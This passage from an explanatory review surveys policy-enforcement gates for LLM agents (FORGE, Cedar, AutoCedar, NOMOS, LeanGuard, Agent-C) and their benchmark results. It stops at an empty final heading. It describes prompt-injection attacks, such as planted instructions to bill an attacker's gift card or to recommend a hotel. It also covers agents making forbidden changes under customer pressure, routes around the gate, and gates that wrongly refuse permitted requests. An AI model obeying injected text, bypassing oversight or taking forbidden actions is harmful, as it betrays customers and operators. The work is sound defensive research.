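Palumbo and colleagues generated five translations of the airline policy in this way, using runs of ten tasks, and tested each on three other tasks. Agents passed 67 of 75 trials with these translations and all 15 with a human-written policy. Each translation passed between 10 and 15 of its 15 trials. Seven of the eight failures were blocked cancellations in a single task. Some translations required a reason covered by insurance for every cancellation, although the airline requires one only when the customer relies on insurance. Others required the customer's latest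 message to confirm the cancellation.

All five translations had matched every recorded decision by the judge. One set of recordings used for the faulty rules contained three attempted cancellations, all of which the judge had marked as violations. A rule that refused every cancellation would also have matched those three decisions. Recordings used for this purpose need to include permitted actions as well as forbidden ones.

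The analyser could have helped here if someone had used it to list all the conditions under which the policy permits a cancellation. An airline employee would have seen that the list was wrong, because every route to a cancellation required a covered reason. The analyser's automatic searches for contradictory or redundant rules would probably have found nothing, since a rule can be too strict without conflicting with any other.

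These analyses are also less complete than the termination guarantee. No algorithm can decide in general whether one recursive Datalog definition covers everything another does. FORGE's analyser therefore treats recursive definitions and negated conditions as symbols, without analysing their contents. It can handle a rule that mentions `Tainted`, but it cannot determine whether two definitions of `Tainted` are equivalent.

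### Six tasks and the whole benchmark

Palumbo and colleagues first tested FORGE on three airline and three retail tasks from τ²-bench. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro attempted each task five times. A later version of the paper covers every task in both domains, with four attempts at each task.

| Tasks | Passed without FORGE | Passed with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Six selected tasks | 57.8% (52 of 90) | 97.8% (88 of 90) |
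| All 50 airline tasks | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| All 114 retail tasks | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The researchers chose the six tasks to represent different kinds of violation. Two of them, in which a customer presses for a cancellation that the airline forbids, account for 25 of the 36 additional passes. This is good evidence that a gate can block forbidden actions that a model would take under pressure, particularly as the agents with FORGE did not have the policy in their prompts and learned of a rule only when it blocked them. The result cannot support an estimate for customer service in general, because the 90 trials repeat only six situations and would not reveal a rule that wrongly blocks some other kind of request.

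The gain on the full benchmark is much smaller. As expected, the gain in airline tasks came where FORGE refused at least one call by a given model. That model's average success on those tasks rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while success stayed at 84.8% on tasks where FORGE refused nothing. Sixteen of the 68 airline runs that included a refusal still failed, and the published figures do not separate wrong refusals from correct ones that the agent handled badly.

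The Datalog policy omits one rule from the written policies, which limits agents to one tool call at a time. With FORGE running, 34% of the airline turns that used tools contained multiple calls. The benchmark does not score this rule either. FORGE's theorem still holds because it covers only the rules in the Datalog policy.

### Cedar's rules and its analyser

A Cedar policy consists of `permit` and `forbid` rules about a principal (whoever is acting), an action, a resource and any further context. This version of the short cancellation rule also includes the ban on cancelling a trip that the customer has begun:

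```
permit (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when { resource.hours <= 24 || resource.business };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when { resource.flown };
```

Cedar denies a request unless some `permit` rule applies, and any `forbid` rule that applies overrides all the permissions. A schema declares the types of user, action and record, along with their attributes. Cedar's validator rejects a rule that refers to an attribute missing from the schema, so it catches attributes that a model invents, such as `resource.refundable`.

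The analyser translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver. It can decide whether a policy permits any requests, whether one policy permits everything another permits, and whether two policies permit exactly the same requests. For the part of Cedar that the translation supports, these answers cover every request the schema allows. If a comparison fails, the analyser produces a request on which the two policies differ. For example, comparing the policy above with a version that uses `<` instead of `<=` would produce the case that z3 found in the first section, an economy booking exactly 24 hours old.

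Cedar's analyser works directly on the rules that the gate enforces, so nobody has to maintain a separate set of formulas. But the analyser needs something to compare a policy with, and it can't use the original policy document because that isn't written in Cedar.

### A generator with two critics

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) leave that comparison to a language model. Their software builds a Cedar schema from the agent's tool definitions. Gemini 3 Pro then writes Cedar rules based on the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy document.

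Two critics review the draft. The "hard" critic is ordinary software that uses Cedar's tools to find syntax errors, schema mismatches, contradictions, and rules that have no effect. The "soft" critic uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess whether the rules match the meaning of the documents. The generator revises its rules in response to both. Cedar's analysis can establish that the rules are well formed and free of certain logical defects, but the check that they match the documents' meaning depends on a language model.

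The evaluation uses MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues wrote one with 88 rules for an earlier study and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their generated policy covers substantially more than 23 of the 88 rules, but they give no number. An appendix lists the Cedar rules that blocked at least one action. Fifteen came from the policy document, and 14 came from a separate step in which Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed constraints from the earlier study's code. The generated policy may also contain rules that never blocked an action, so the count of 15 does not measure coverage or show an improvement on the 23 hand-coded rules.

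The main evidence is how often the rules block recorded runs. Mondl and colleagues replayed runs from three set-ups. Among the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, the Cedar rules blocked all 99 adversarial runs and 253 of the 259 ordinary ones. A policy that refused every change would have blocked all the runs in both groups.

Mondl and colleagues interpret the blocks as violations of rules that the earlier study had not coded. That may be right in many cases. The two rules that blocked most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change, and an agent that hadn't been told about those rules would break them constantly. But nobody checked which blocks were correct, so it is unclear from the figures how many blocks reflect better coverage and how many are false refusals. In a replay, the agent also can't ask for confirmation and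 try again.

Cedar's analyser could not settle this either. It could show that the policy permits a change once the customer has confirmed it, but not whether the surrounding software ever records a confirmation, which depends on state extraction.

### AutoCedar's floors and ceilings

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the analyser a target to check against. A language model proposes the meaning of a policy in small pieces, and a person or another model approves each piece before anyone writes the final rules. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album through an app. Her band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans can stream tracks after their release, and the app denies every other request.

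The first pieces define the schema. In the example run, the model linked each album to a band and each band to its members. It could easily have given each user a text label such as "band member" instead, but then a member of any band could download this album. Vatsa and colleagues stress that no later check could detect that mistake, because every later check uses the schema's vocabulary.

Next, the model maps how the sentences combine. "The producer may also download" could add a second group of people or narrow the first to band members who are also producers. The map must record one reading, here the first, and apply the embargo to both groups. If the document does not indicate whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the software asks the reviewer. The one-directional cancellation formula left this question open.

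From the approved pieces, ordinary software calculates floors and ceilings, which are themselves short Cedar policies. A floor contains requests that the final policy must permit, and a ceiling contains all those it may permit. If F, P and C stand for the sets of requests permitted by a floor, the final policy and a ceiling for the same kind of action, the analyser has to prove

F ⊆ P ⊆ C

Downloads have one floor for band members and another for the producer, both limited to tracks that are not under embargo. Because the list is complete, the ceiling is the union of the two floors, so the document fully determines which downloads the final policy permits. When a document does not settle some requests, they fall between the floors and the ceiling, and the policy may permit or deny them.

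A language model then writes the final policy. If the policy left out the embargo, the analyser would return a request to download an embargoed track, and the software would prompt the model to tighten the policy. If it left out the producer, the software would prompt the model to loosen it. The specification stays fixed, so the model cannot pass by weakening it, which it could do in interwhen's proof loop.

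This search isn't needed for targets that AutoCedar has calculated, because, as Vatsa and colleagues point out, joining the floors together already produces a valid policy that passes them. The model is needed for targets from elsewhere, such as those in their benchmark, CedarBench. AutoCedar found a policy that met the target in all 221 CedarBench tasks, but the benchmark supplied both the schema and the target.

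Two other tests also cover the harder step of working out what the text means. AutoCedar's result was equivalent to a separately prepared reference policy in 178 of 200 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. In AutoCedar's other 22 cases, the target either differed from the reference or did not specify something that the reference specified.

The other test used 316 access requests based on requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. The schemas from direct generation could express 253, and its policies decided 109 of those correctly. If requests that a schema could not express count as failures, AutoCedar handled 85% of the total correctly and direct generation 34%. Of AutoCedar's 48 failures, 46 came from vocabulary missing from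 its schemas, which comparing two Cedar policies cannot reveal.

AutoCedar checks only actions that the document allows or restricts. If the document never mentions deleting tracks and the model adds a rule that permits it, no floor or ceiling will expose the extra permission. An operator could prevent this by adding an empty ceiling for every action the document omits.

### What the languages leave out

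Cedar evaluates each request without any memory of earlier ones, so it cannot directly express a rule such as "check the patient's allergies before ordering medication". The usual workaround is for other software to record whether the check happened and pass the answer to Cedar as an attribute. The analyser then accepts any value for that attribute, including values no real run could produce. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to add rules about order and past actions. LeanGuard writes such rules in Lean instead.

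FORGE uses its graph to enforce the order of actions. In one case study, a coding agent may not publish its code until a security scan has passed for every recent edit. The scan must depend on the edit in the graph, so scanning first and editing afterwards does not satisfy the rule. A gate can enforce a duty in this way, by making it a condition of a later action. It cannot enforce a duty with no later action to block, such as telling a customer about a fee. It also cannot enforce a ban on saying something unless the message itself passes through the gate. In AgentDojo, some attacks on FORGE succeeded because the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its reply.

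Policy sentences that require interpreting text are harder still to translate. In another FORGE case study, a personal assistant may tell a manager when someone is busy but not why. Datalog cannot recognise a reason, so the rule calls a language model to read the reply. Palumbo and colleagues defend such outside functions as the policy writer's deliberate choice, and recommend combining them with rules that need no interpretation. They concede that a missed reason is a privacy breach and that nobody knows the language model's error rate under attack. Datalog's guarantee of termination does not extend to the outside function, and the analyser cannot inspect it. NOMOS is stricter and uses a closed vocabulary that it can check without a solver.

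Such functions often produce a probability, which Datalog has to turn into true or false. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can hide a violation. Suppose a rule forbids sending data to an outside service if any earlier message mentions a confidential client. A classifier gives one message a probability of 0.45 and another 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, both become false and the rule allows the data to be sent.

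The probability that *at least one* message mentions the client may be higher. It is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59 if the two are independent, and 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 if they never occur together. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the worst case, so they need no assumption about how the facts are related. An exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts. Their faster approximation may overstate the risk but never understates it.

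If the second message mentions the client only when the first does, the true probability is 0.45, and a gate that blocks above 0.5 refuses a call it should have allowed. The bound also depends on the classifier's probabilities being right. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot make the classifier fail more often, which is doubtful when an attacker can write the text the classifier reads.

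## NOMOS and the defects found in extracted rules

Datalog and Cedar restrict the language in which a model writes rules. NOMOS, a system from October 2026, is more restrictive and only lets the model choose conditions from a list that people have prepared. Yu and colleagues also used NOMOS to measure how often model-extracted rules fail when software enforces them exactly as written, which developers of similar systems had not reported.

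### From policy sentence to enforced rule

NOMOS compiles a policy in four passes:

1. Software splits the document into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause.
3. Software checks the candidates and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. Software writes out the surviving rules with the policy sentences behind them, and reports every repair and rejection.

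Only pass 2 uses a language model. The main experiments used gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model that an organisation can run on its own machines.

The prepared list has 34 conditions for the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench. Each condition is a predicate, such as `passenger_count_changed`, and people wrote the code that evaluates it. The model completes the phrase "block when" with a predicate and names the tools the rule should guard. In an earlier version, the model wrote conditions freely, and some rules were reversed, so they blocked the case the policy permits. Yu and colleagues report that these reversals disappeared once software derived each rule's direction from the chosen condition.

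Some rules forbid a call while their predicate is true. Others are preconditions, such as `user_confirmed`, and block a call until their predicate becomes true. When a fact is missing, a forbidding rule lets the call through, while a precondition blocks it.

For the airline's cancellation clause, the model only had to connect the sentence to the predicate `cancellation_ineligible` and the tool `cancel_reservation`. People wrote the predicate's code, including the four grounds for cancelling and whether exactly 24 hours counts as "within". NOMOS avoids the mistakes that models made with this clause in Datalog and SMT formulas, but only because people do that part of the translation. Yu and colleagues have not released the predicate code, so outsiders cannot check how it handles the 24-hour boundary.

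The model's output varies from run to run, so NOMOS extracts the rules five times and keeps a combination of predicate and tool only if a majority of the extractions contain it. This filters out occasional errors, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

At run time, the gate takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the customer has agreed to a charge. Yu and colleagues tested the gate on AgentDojo under security policies they wrote themselves. It cut the success rate of planted instructions from 7–70% to 0–3.6% across four task areas, but ordinary task success fell by 5 to 76 percentage points. The drop was largest where the agent's work involves acting on things it has read.

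Each confirmation covers one attempt to change a record. In one run, the customer agreed to a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation, and the agent then transferred the customer to a human. An airline might reasonably want this strictness for payments, but here it stopped a booking the customer had just approved.

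### Five kinds of defect

The five extractions produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for retail. Every candidate named real tools, but many could not have worked:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| The predicate reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
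| Nothing in the domain can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule applies to every tool without good reason | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation by finding their user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that look up the user ID, so no conversation could have got past its first step. NOMOS kept the rule but exempted those two tools.

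The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to the booking database. The rule the model extracted also required it for eight tools that only look up information or do calculations, so an agent would have needed the customer's confirmation to check a flight's status. NOMOS limited the rule to tools that change records.

In five of the eight airline candidates with a missing argument, the model attached an insurance rule to the tool for changing flights, which doesn't take the argument the rule needs. The retail policy requires agents to collect all the items to be changed into a list before calling a tool. The model attached this requirement to the tools for changing an order's address and payment method, although neither takes a list of items. On τ²-bench, a rule with this defect would permanently block its tool.

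The condition that could not be met was a login requirement for the airline, which has no login tool. The most common defect was attaching rules to every tool. In a separate extraction, for instance, the model applied a compensation condition to all airline tools, including the one for booking flights.

NOMOS finds these defects by comparing names, without a solver or another model. Suppose a candidate has predicate p and names the tools C. Let S be the tools that exist in the domain, A(t) the arguments that tool t accepts, R(p) the arguments that p reads, and E(p) the tools that can satisfy the rule's condition. If p reads at least one argument, the rule keeps the tools

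T = {t ∈ C ∩ S : R(p) ∩ A(t) ≠ ∅} \ E(p)

If p reads no arguments, the rule keeps everything in C ∩ S except E(p). For a confirmation rule, the software also removes every read-only tool. It rejects the candidate if T is empty, or if the condition needs one of the tools in E(p) and none of them exists in the domain. In the retail login rule, E(p) contains the two login tools, so subtracting them removes the deadlock. People must fill in R and E for each predicate, and an error in either table could make the check give the wrong result.

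NOMOS repaired 5 of the 29 faulty airline candidates and rejected the other 24. For retail, it repaired 5 and rejected 2. The vote then removed 3 airline candidates and 1 retail candidate, and merging duplicates removed another 42 from airline and 45 from retail. That left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

The percentages in the table do not measure what share of a policy the model misunderstood, because one mistake can recur in all five extractions. The five copies of the insurance error are consistent with this. An ablation is a better guide. Yu and colleagues drew a new set of candidates and switched off the checks and the vote, and 8 of the resulting 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. With everything switched on, there were 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, and none had these defects.

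The clean result was almost guaranteed, because the criteria for a rule that "cannot function" closely match the checks themselves. Yu and colleagues also judged the unchecked rules only by inspection, without running agents with them. However, the ablation shows that voting cannot replace the checks. When they switched off only the check for self-blocking rules, the login deadlock passed the vote and stayed in the retail rules.

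A stronger model makes some of the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues had a frontier model extract the airline rules for $1.02, and six of its 91 candidate rules read an argument that the tool lacked. The model also produced a login rule that would have refused every call to all 14 tools. The extraction-stage checks missed this rule, but the gate repeats most of those checks when it loads a rule file, and the gate dropped the rule then.

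The checks test each rule separately for deadlocks, so two rules can both pass even if each blocks the tool the other needs. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and the gate loaded it without a warning.

Structural checks also do little to detect errors in meaning. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports that such checks caught only 11 of 120 access rules that researchers had deliberately broadened, for instance from a patient's ID number to the whole patient record. In the paper's own system, a fixed template ensured that every output compiled, but the model still misread 31 of 714 sentences.

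### A ban on requesting payment

The clearest error of meaning in NOMOS came from the telecom policy. An agent may send a customer a payment request for an overdue bill, but the tool does not check the bill's status, so the policy tells the agent always to check that the bill is overdue first. The correct rule would block a request for a bill that is *not* overdue. During development, NOMOS instead produced a rule that blocked payment requests while the customer had an overdue bill.

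The rule passed every structural check. Its predicate, `overdue_bill_outstanding`, was on the list, and the payment tool existed and took the right arguments. The same rule correctly guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, because the agent may restore service only after the customer has paid all overdue bills. Using one direction for the predicate everywhere cannot prevent this mistake, since the two tools need opposite directions.

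Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over transcripts of an agent working on the telecom tasks without a gate. For each combination of rule and tool, the software counted the calls that the gate would have refused in runs that passed the benchmark. Under this rule, the gate would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in these runs, but none of the 44 calls to restore a line. Since 49 of the 96 successful runs sent a payment request, enforcing the rule would have obstructed about half of them. Deleting the rule would have removed the useful restriction on restoring lines, so the right repair was to detach the rule from the payment tool only.

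Unlike the tests that ToolGuard and VeriGuard generate, past transcripts don't depend on the model's reading of the policy. But an operator needs enough of them, and some way to tell which runs were handled correctly. Replay also checks only for excessive refusals, so a rule that is too weak and never blocks anything appears harmless.

NOMOS flags a combination if it would have refused at least 90% of the calls. Yu and colleagues set the threshold below 100% because of the payment rule, which would have let two requests through. On the airline tasks, the highest refusal rate was 5 of 6 new bookings, followed by 31 of 43 flight changes. Most of these refusals came from the confirmation rule, because the unguarded agent often made several changes after a single "yes". One more refusal among the six bookings would have put that rate over the threshold, so someone has to check the calls that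 led to a flag before removing a rule.

### Fewer violations and fewer changes

Yu and colleagues then tested the 10 airline and 5 retail rules on τ²-bench, using gemma-4-26B as both agent and simulated customer. They ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times and each of the 114 retail tasks four times. To measure violations, they wrote separate reference rules by hand, 16 for airline and 11 for retail, and applied them to the recorded calls that changed the database.

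| Domain | Gate | Record-changing calls | Violations | Violation rate | Rate if one confirmation can cover several changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | None | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline | NOMOS | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail | None | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail | NOMOS | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The number of airline calls fell by two thirds, and the gate refused 226 attempts. The policy requires the agent to list the details and obtain explicit confirmation before "any actions", which could mean that each change needs its own confirmation or that a customer can approve several listed changes with one "yes". Under the first reading, compliant calls went from 119 without the gate to 113 with it, which suggests that the gate removed little except violations. Under the second, the unguarded agent made about 223 compliant calls, and the gate roughly halved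 them. On retail, compliant calls rose under both readings.

Airline task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, and the share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose from 20% to 32%. The improvement was statistically significant for pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4, but not for single attempts or all five. Success was 42.8% with the 16 hand-written reference rules as the gate, so the compiled rules did at least as well. Retail task success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could be chance.

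However, an agent that never changed any records could pass 40% to 48% of the airline tasks, provided it gave customers the right information. NOMOS's 47.6% falls within that range. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) count the tasks whose correct outcome changes no records, and find 24 of 50 in their version of the benchmark and 20 in an older one.

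A second agent in the NOMOS experiments, Llama-3.3-70B, came close to this extreme. With the gate, it made 28 changes in 250 runs, down from 413, and its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. At least 89 of its 117 successful runs therefore changed nothing. These airline results are good evidence that the gate prevents forbidden changes, but weak evidence that the agent can still do the airline's work.

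The retail results are more convincing on that point because the agent remained almost as active while its violations fell by nearly four fifths. Without the gate, 52 of the 239 passing runs contained a violation, compared with 11 of 229 with it. The share of all runs that both passed and had no violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. If one confirmation can cover several changes, that share rose only from 47.1% to 47.8%.

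Most of the 40 remaining retail violations came from gaps in coverage. In 21 of them, the agent sent a refund to a forbidden destination or exchanged an item for the same item, and NOMOS had no rule against either. In another 14, the agent violated the confirmation requirement, mostly because the compiled rule did not guard the tool that changes a customer's default address. NOMOS had extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

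### Errors shared with the reference rules

The reference rules also missed those refunds and exchanges at first. Yu and colleagues found the problem by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately judge 160 recorded calls. After they added two reference rules, the measured violation rate for retail with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

Claude was not a reliable judge either. Its agreement with the reference rules was no better than chance, with disagreements on 77 calls. Based on the records, Claude was wrong in 30 of these cases. In one, it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour window. Another 43 disagreements depended on what counts as a confirmation. Only 3 came from errors in the reference rules, and these led to the correction.

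A separate audit of calls that NOMOS would have refused in successful runs found a rule that was too broad. The airline policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified," so NOMOS attached the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy` to the tool that changes flights. But agents also use that tool to change cabins, which another clause allows for basic-economy customers who keep their flights. The gate would therefore refuse upgrades that the policy allows.

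This audit covered 43 airline and 66 retail refusals. Claude considered 57 of the 109 refused calls permissible, and 48 of those again depended on how much one confirmation covers. Of the other nine, six were retail logins on which the records supported NOMOS, and three were cabin upgrades that NOMOS had wrongly refused. Yu and colleagues found a fourth wrongly refused upgrade, which Claude had missed because it misread the same sentence.

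The reference rules could not have revealed this problem, because they attach the same predicate to the same tool. In a replay of the unguarded airline runs, they matched all 228 of NOMOS's refusals, including the mistaken ones. They also counted ten cabin changes as violations, though no other rule forbade them. Leaving these out lowers the unguarded violation rate only from 66.3% to 63.5%, so the main result still holds. But Yu and colleagues wrote both the predicates and the reference rules, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either matches the policy. However, they published every enforced rule with its source, so an airline employee can compare each rule with the text it came from.

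### Compiling the airline policy in one call

Zhang and colleagues provide a second measurement of how well a model can extract rules from the airline policy. They had Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, compile the whole document in a single call. It produced 16 rules for the six tools that change records, again using a vocabulary that people had prepared. The rules gave the expected verdict on 32 of 33 hand-written tests, failing one about a ban on paying for flight changes with a travel certificate. They also allowed all 49 record changes in the benchmark's reference solutions.

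This is an impressive score for one call, but people had adjusted the vocabulary after comparing it with those reference solutions. One adjustment allowed customers to switch between airports in the same city. The other removed the written policy's ban on cancelling a partly flown trip, because some reference solutions cancel such trips. One of the 33 tests therefore requires the gate to let a business-class customer cancel after flying part of the trip. As with the 2 GB data top-up in interwhen, the test measures agreement with the benchmark, and a gate that followed the policy would fail it.

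The result also varied from one compilation to the next. When the researchers recompiled the same document using the vocabulary from before the adjustments, the new rules passed 28 of the 33 tests and would have blocked 10 of the 49 correct changes. The older vocabulary accounts for two of the five failed tests but none of the ten blocked changes. The blocked changes came mainly from a stricter reading of the basic-economy rules, which NOMOS also got wrong.

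With the original 16 rules as a gate, Qwen3-235B's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 39% to 54%, and the share of runs with a wrong change fell from 54% to 35%. A smaller agent, Qwen3.6-35B, improved only from 73.0% to 75.5%, which could be chance. Without the gate, the larger model attempted something the rules forbid in 24 of 100 runs, compared with 7 of 200 for the smaller one. In most of the smaller model's wrong changes, the policy allowed the request but a detail such as the flight or payment method was wrong, and these rules cannot detect such errors.

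Zhang and colleagues also tried a softer version that rejected a forbidden call the first time, with an explanation, and allowed it if the agent repeated it. Qwen3-235B's success rate with this version was 49%. The software issued 30 warnings, and the agent still made eight forbidden changes, usually after the simulated customer had pressed for an exception.

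## LeanGuard and a proved enforcement engine

NOMOS checks the rules it compiles, but whoever runs the gate still has to trust the code that combines those rules into a verdict. A bug there could undo every rule at once, for instance by skipping a prohibition whenever some other rule allows the call. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) rules out such bugs with a proof in Lean. Its gate, LeanGuard, can also enforce rules about earlier events, which Cedar cannot express directly.

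### How the gate decides

A LeanGuard policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. A permit places a call in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition the call must also meet, and a forbid blocks the call outright. Let c stand for the proposed call together with the facts of the case and the history of earlier events. The gate for a policy P then follows this formula:

D_P(c) = allow ⇔ ⋁ p(c) ∧ ⋀ r(c) ∧ ⋀ ¬f(c) ∧ ErrorFree_P(c)

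At least one permit p must hold, every applicable requirement r must hold, no applicable forbid f may hold, and the evaluation must finish without an error.

In the paper's example, a retail agent is arranging an exchange when it reads a planted instruction to bill the price difference to an attacker's gift card. A permit covers the exchange tool, but the gate refuses the call because two requirements fail: the customer has not confirmed the exchange, and the card is not on the account.

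The last condition in the formula deals with missing data. Suppose a rule allows changes only to orders that have not shipped, and the software cannot read an order's status. If the engine treated "has shipped" as false, "has not shipped" would be true and the change would go through. LeanGuard records an error instead, and refuses the call if any relevant rule produces one. FORGE, NOMOS and interwhen can all let a call through when a fact is missing. LeanGuard's choice is safer, but faults in the surrounding software cause false refusals. In the τ²-bench tests, LeanGuard stopped 72 calls because of a fault in handling the precision of prices.

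### Rules about earlier events

LeanGuard has three operators for looking back over the history: "previous", "once" and "since". They are standard in software monitoring, and *Reelay* (2026), a general monitoring framework, offers the same three. A retail conversation shows how they differ. The agent checks the status of order A, changes its delivery address, checks the status of order B, and then proposes to cancel order A.

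| Operator | Condition for cancelling order A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| previous | The last event concerning order A was a status check | False, because it was the address change |
| once | The agent has checked order A's status at some point | True |
| since | Nothing has changed order A since the agent checked its status | False, because the address changed |

Each condition covers only events that concern order A. Without that restriction, "previous" would be true, because the last event of any kind was a status check on order B. A rule can also set a time limit, such as a confirmation within the last ten minutes. The retail policy requires only that the agent has read an order's status before changing the order, which is a "once" condition.

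History also matters when a tool fails to reply. If a refund call times out, the agent may try again and refund the customer twice. LeanGuard records a reservation before the tool runs, so an operation allowed only once becomes unavailable immediately. The reservation stays unresolved while the outcome is unknown, and the customer may have to wait for someone to find out whether the money went through.

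As in NOMOS, each confirmation works only once. It applies to one action with specific arguments, and to the state of the records when the customer saw the details, so a "yes" to one exchange cannot authorise an exchange involving a different item.

### What the theorem establishes

interwhen's proofs tie individual verifiers to specifications that the same model wrote. LeanGuard's proof concerns the engine, and compares it with a definition of temporal logic that other people wrote for general use. Vin and Miller (2025), in *LeanLTL*, present a Lean library for stating and proving claims about sequences of events, which they call traces.

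LeanLTL's operators refer to the future, and its developers mention past-time operators only as a possible addition. Sankar and colleagues therefore reverse the history, so that the newest event comes first and each step along the trace goes further into the past. "Previous" then becomes LeanLTL's "next", "once" becomes "finally", and "since" becomes "until". LeanLTL does not allow traces of length zero, so they add an empty state at the end to make even an empty history a valid trace.

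The central proof shows that the engine returns true for a formula exactly when the reversed history satisfies the LeanLTL version of that formula. Further proofs extend this to the whole admission decision, including the error condition. Lean checks all of these proofs when someone builds the policy, so individual tool calls don't need their own. A script also rejects any exported theorem that depends on `sorry` or a non-standard axiom.

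Theorem 1 of the paper states the resulting safety guarantee. For every policy and context, if LeanGuard allows a call, the context satisfies the LeanLTL interpretation of the admission formula. A gate that refused every call would also satisfy this theorem. The equivalence proof is stronger because it also shows that the engine never refuses a call that the formal policy admits.

The comparison is not fully independent. LeanLTL doesn't cover time limits or the restriction to one order or customer, so LeanGuard had to define their meaning itself. The proof also doesn't check the functions that implement basic conditions, such as "the booking is at most 24 hours old". The engine and the LeanLTL interpretation would both use the same function for that condition, so the theorem would still hold if the function were wrong, as with the 42-hour limit in the first section.

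Sankar and colleagues need two assumptions to turn the theorem into a guarantee about real actions. The first is that LeanGuard's observations match the real environment. Each domain has its own software to read the database and derive the facts, and the proof does not cover that software. The second is that every consequential call passes through the gate. An agent with another route to the database could avoid the check. In telecom, the agent can also act through the simulated customer. Barres and colleagues give this customer 30 phone tools that the LeanGuard policy does not cover.

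### Zero forbidden calls on τ²-bench

A language model drafted the rules for τ²-bench from the written policies, and people reviewed and corrected the drafts. The result is 45 rules for the agent's 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. They cover only the parts of the policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. The experiments used the corrected rules, so they do not show how accurate the drafts were.

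Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. Each model attempted every task once without the gate, once with a gate that only reported that the call had not run, and once with a gate that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

| Result | No gate | Bare refusals | Refusals with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed a record | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
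| Task success, all domains | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Task success, retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Task success, airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Task success, telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| Runs flagged by a model judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The researchers found the 33 calls by replaying the unguarded runs through the Lean rules. The calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number is probably well above 33, because a replay cannot show whether the customer confirmed a change. Across the two guarded set-ups, confirmation rules stopped 338 calls.

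Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros follow by construction. The same rules determine which calls may run and which count as forbidden, so any gate that correctly enforced its own rules would score zero. The zeros confirm that the software worked as designed, but they are not evidence that it enforced the airline's or the shop's policy.

The same caution applies to *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system, Agent-C, uses an SMT solver to check a tool call while the model is still writing it, and has the model try again if the call would break a rule. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance on retail and airline tasks rose from 77.4% to 100%, and task success from 71.8% to 75.2%.

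Two of the paper's example rules differ from the policy they formalise. The retail policy lets customers prove their identity by email or by name and zip code, but the first rule accepts only an email lookup, so it would refuse customers who identified themselves by name and zip code. The policy also limits refunds to the original payment method or an *existing* gift card, but the second rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". interwhen's Lean example has the same gap.

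LeanGuard's rules also depart from the written policy. Two of them are deliberately stricter than the benchmark's, including one that allows only one modification per order. LeanGuard could therefore wrongly refuse a customer who wanted to change the address and then an item on the same order. Across the two guarded set-ups, 164 of the 1,702 stopped calls broke only the stricter rules, though some of those calls may have been pointless repeats.

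This may help explain why retail success fell by 7.9 percentage points even with feedback. The overall fall of 1.8 points was not statistically significant, but it combines the retail loss with small gains elsewhere. The retail drop is probably real, because retail success also fell, from 86.9% to 75.0%, when Qwen3.5-4B was run four times on each task in the official test split.

### What the audit found

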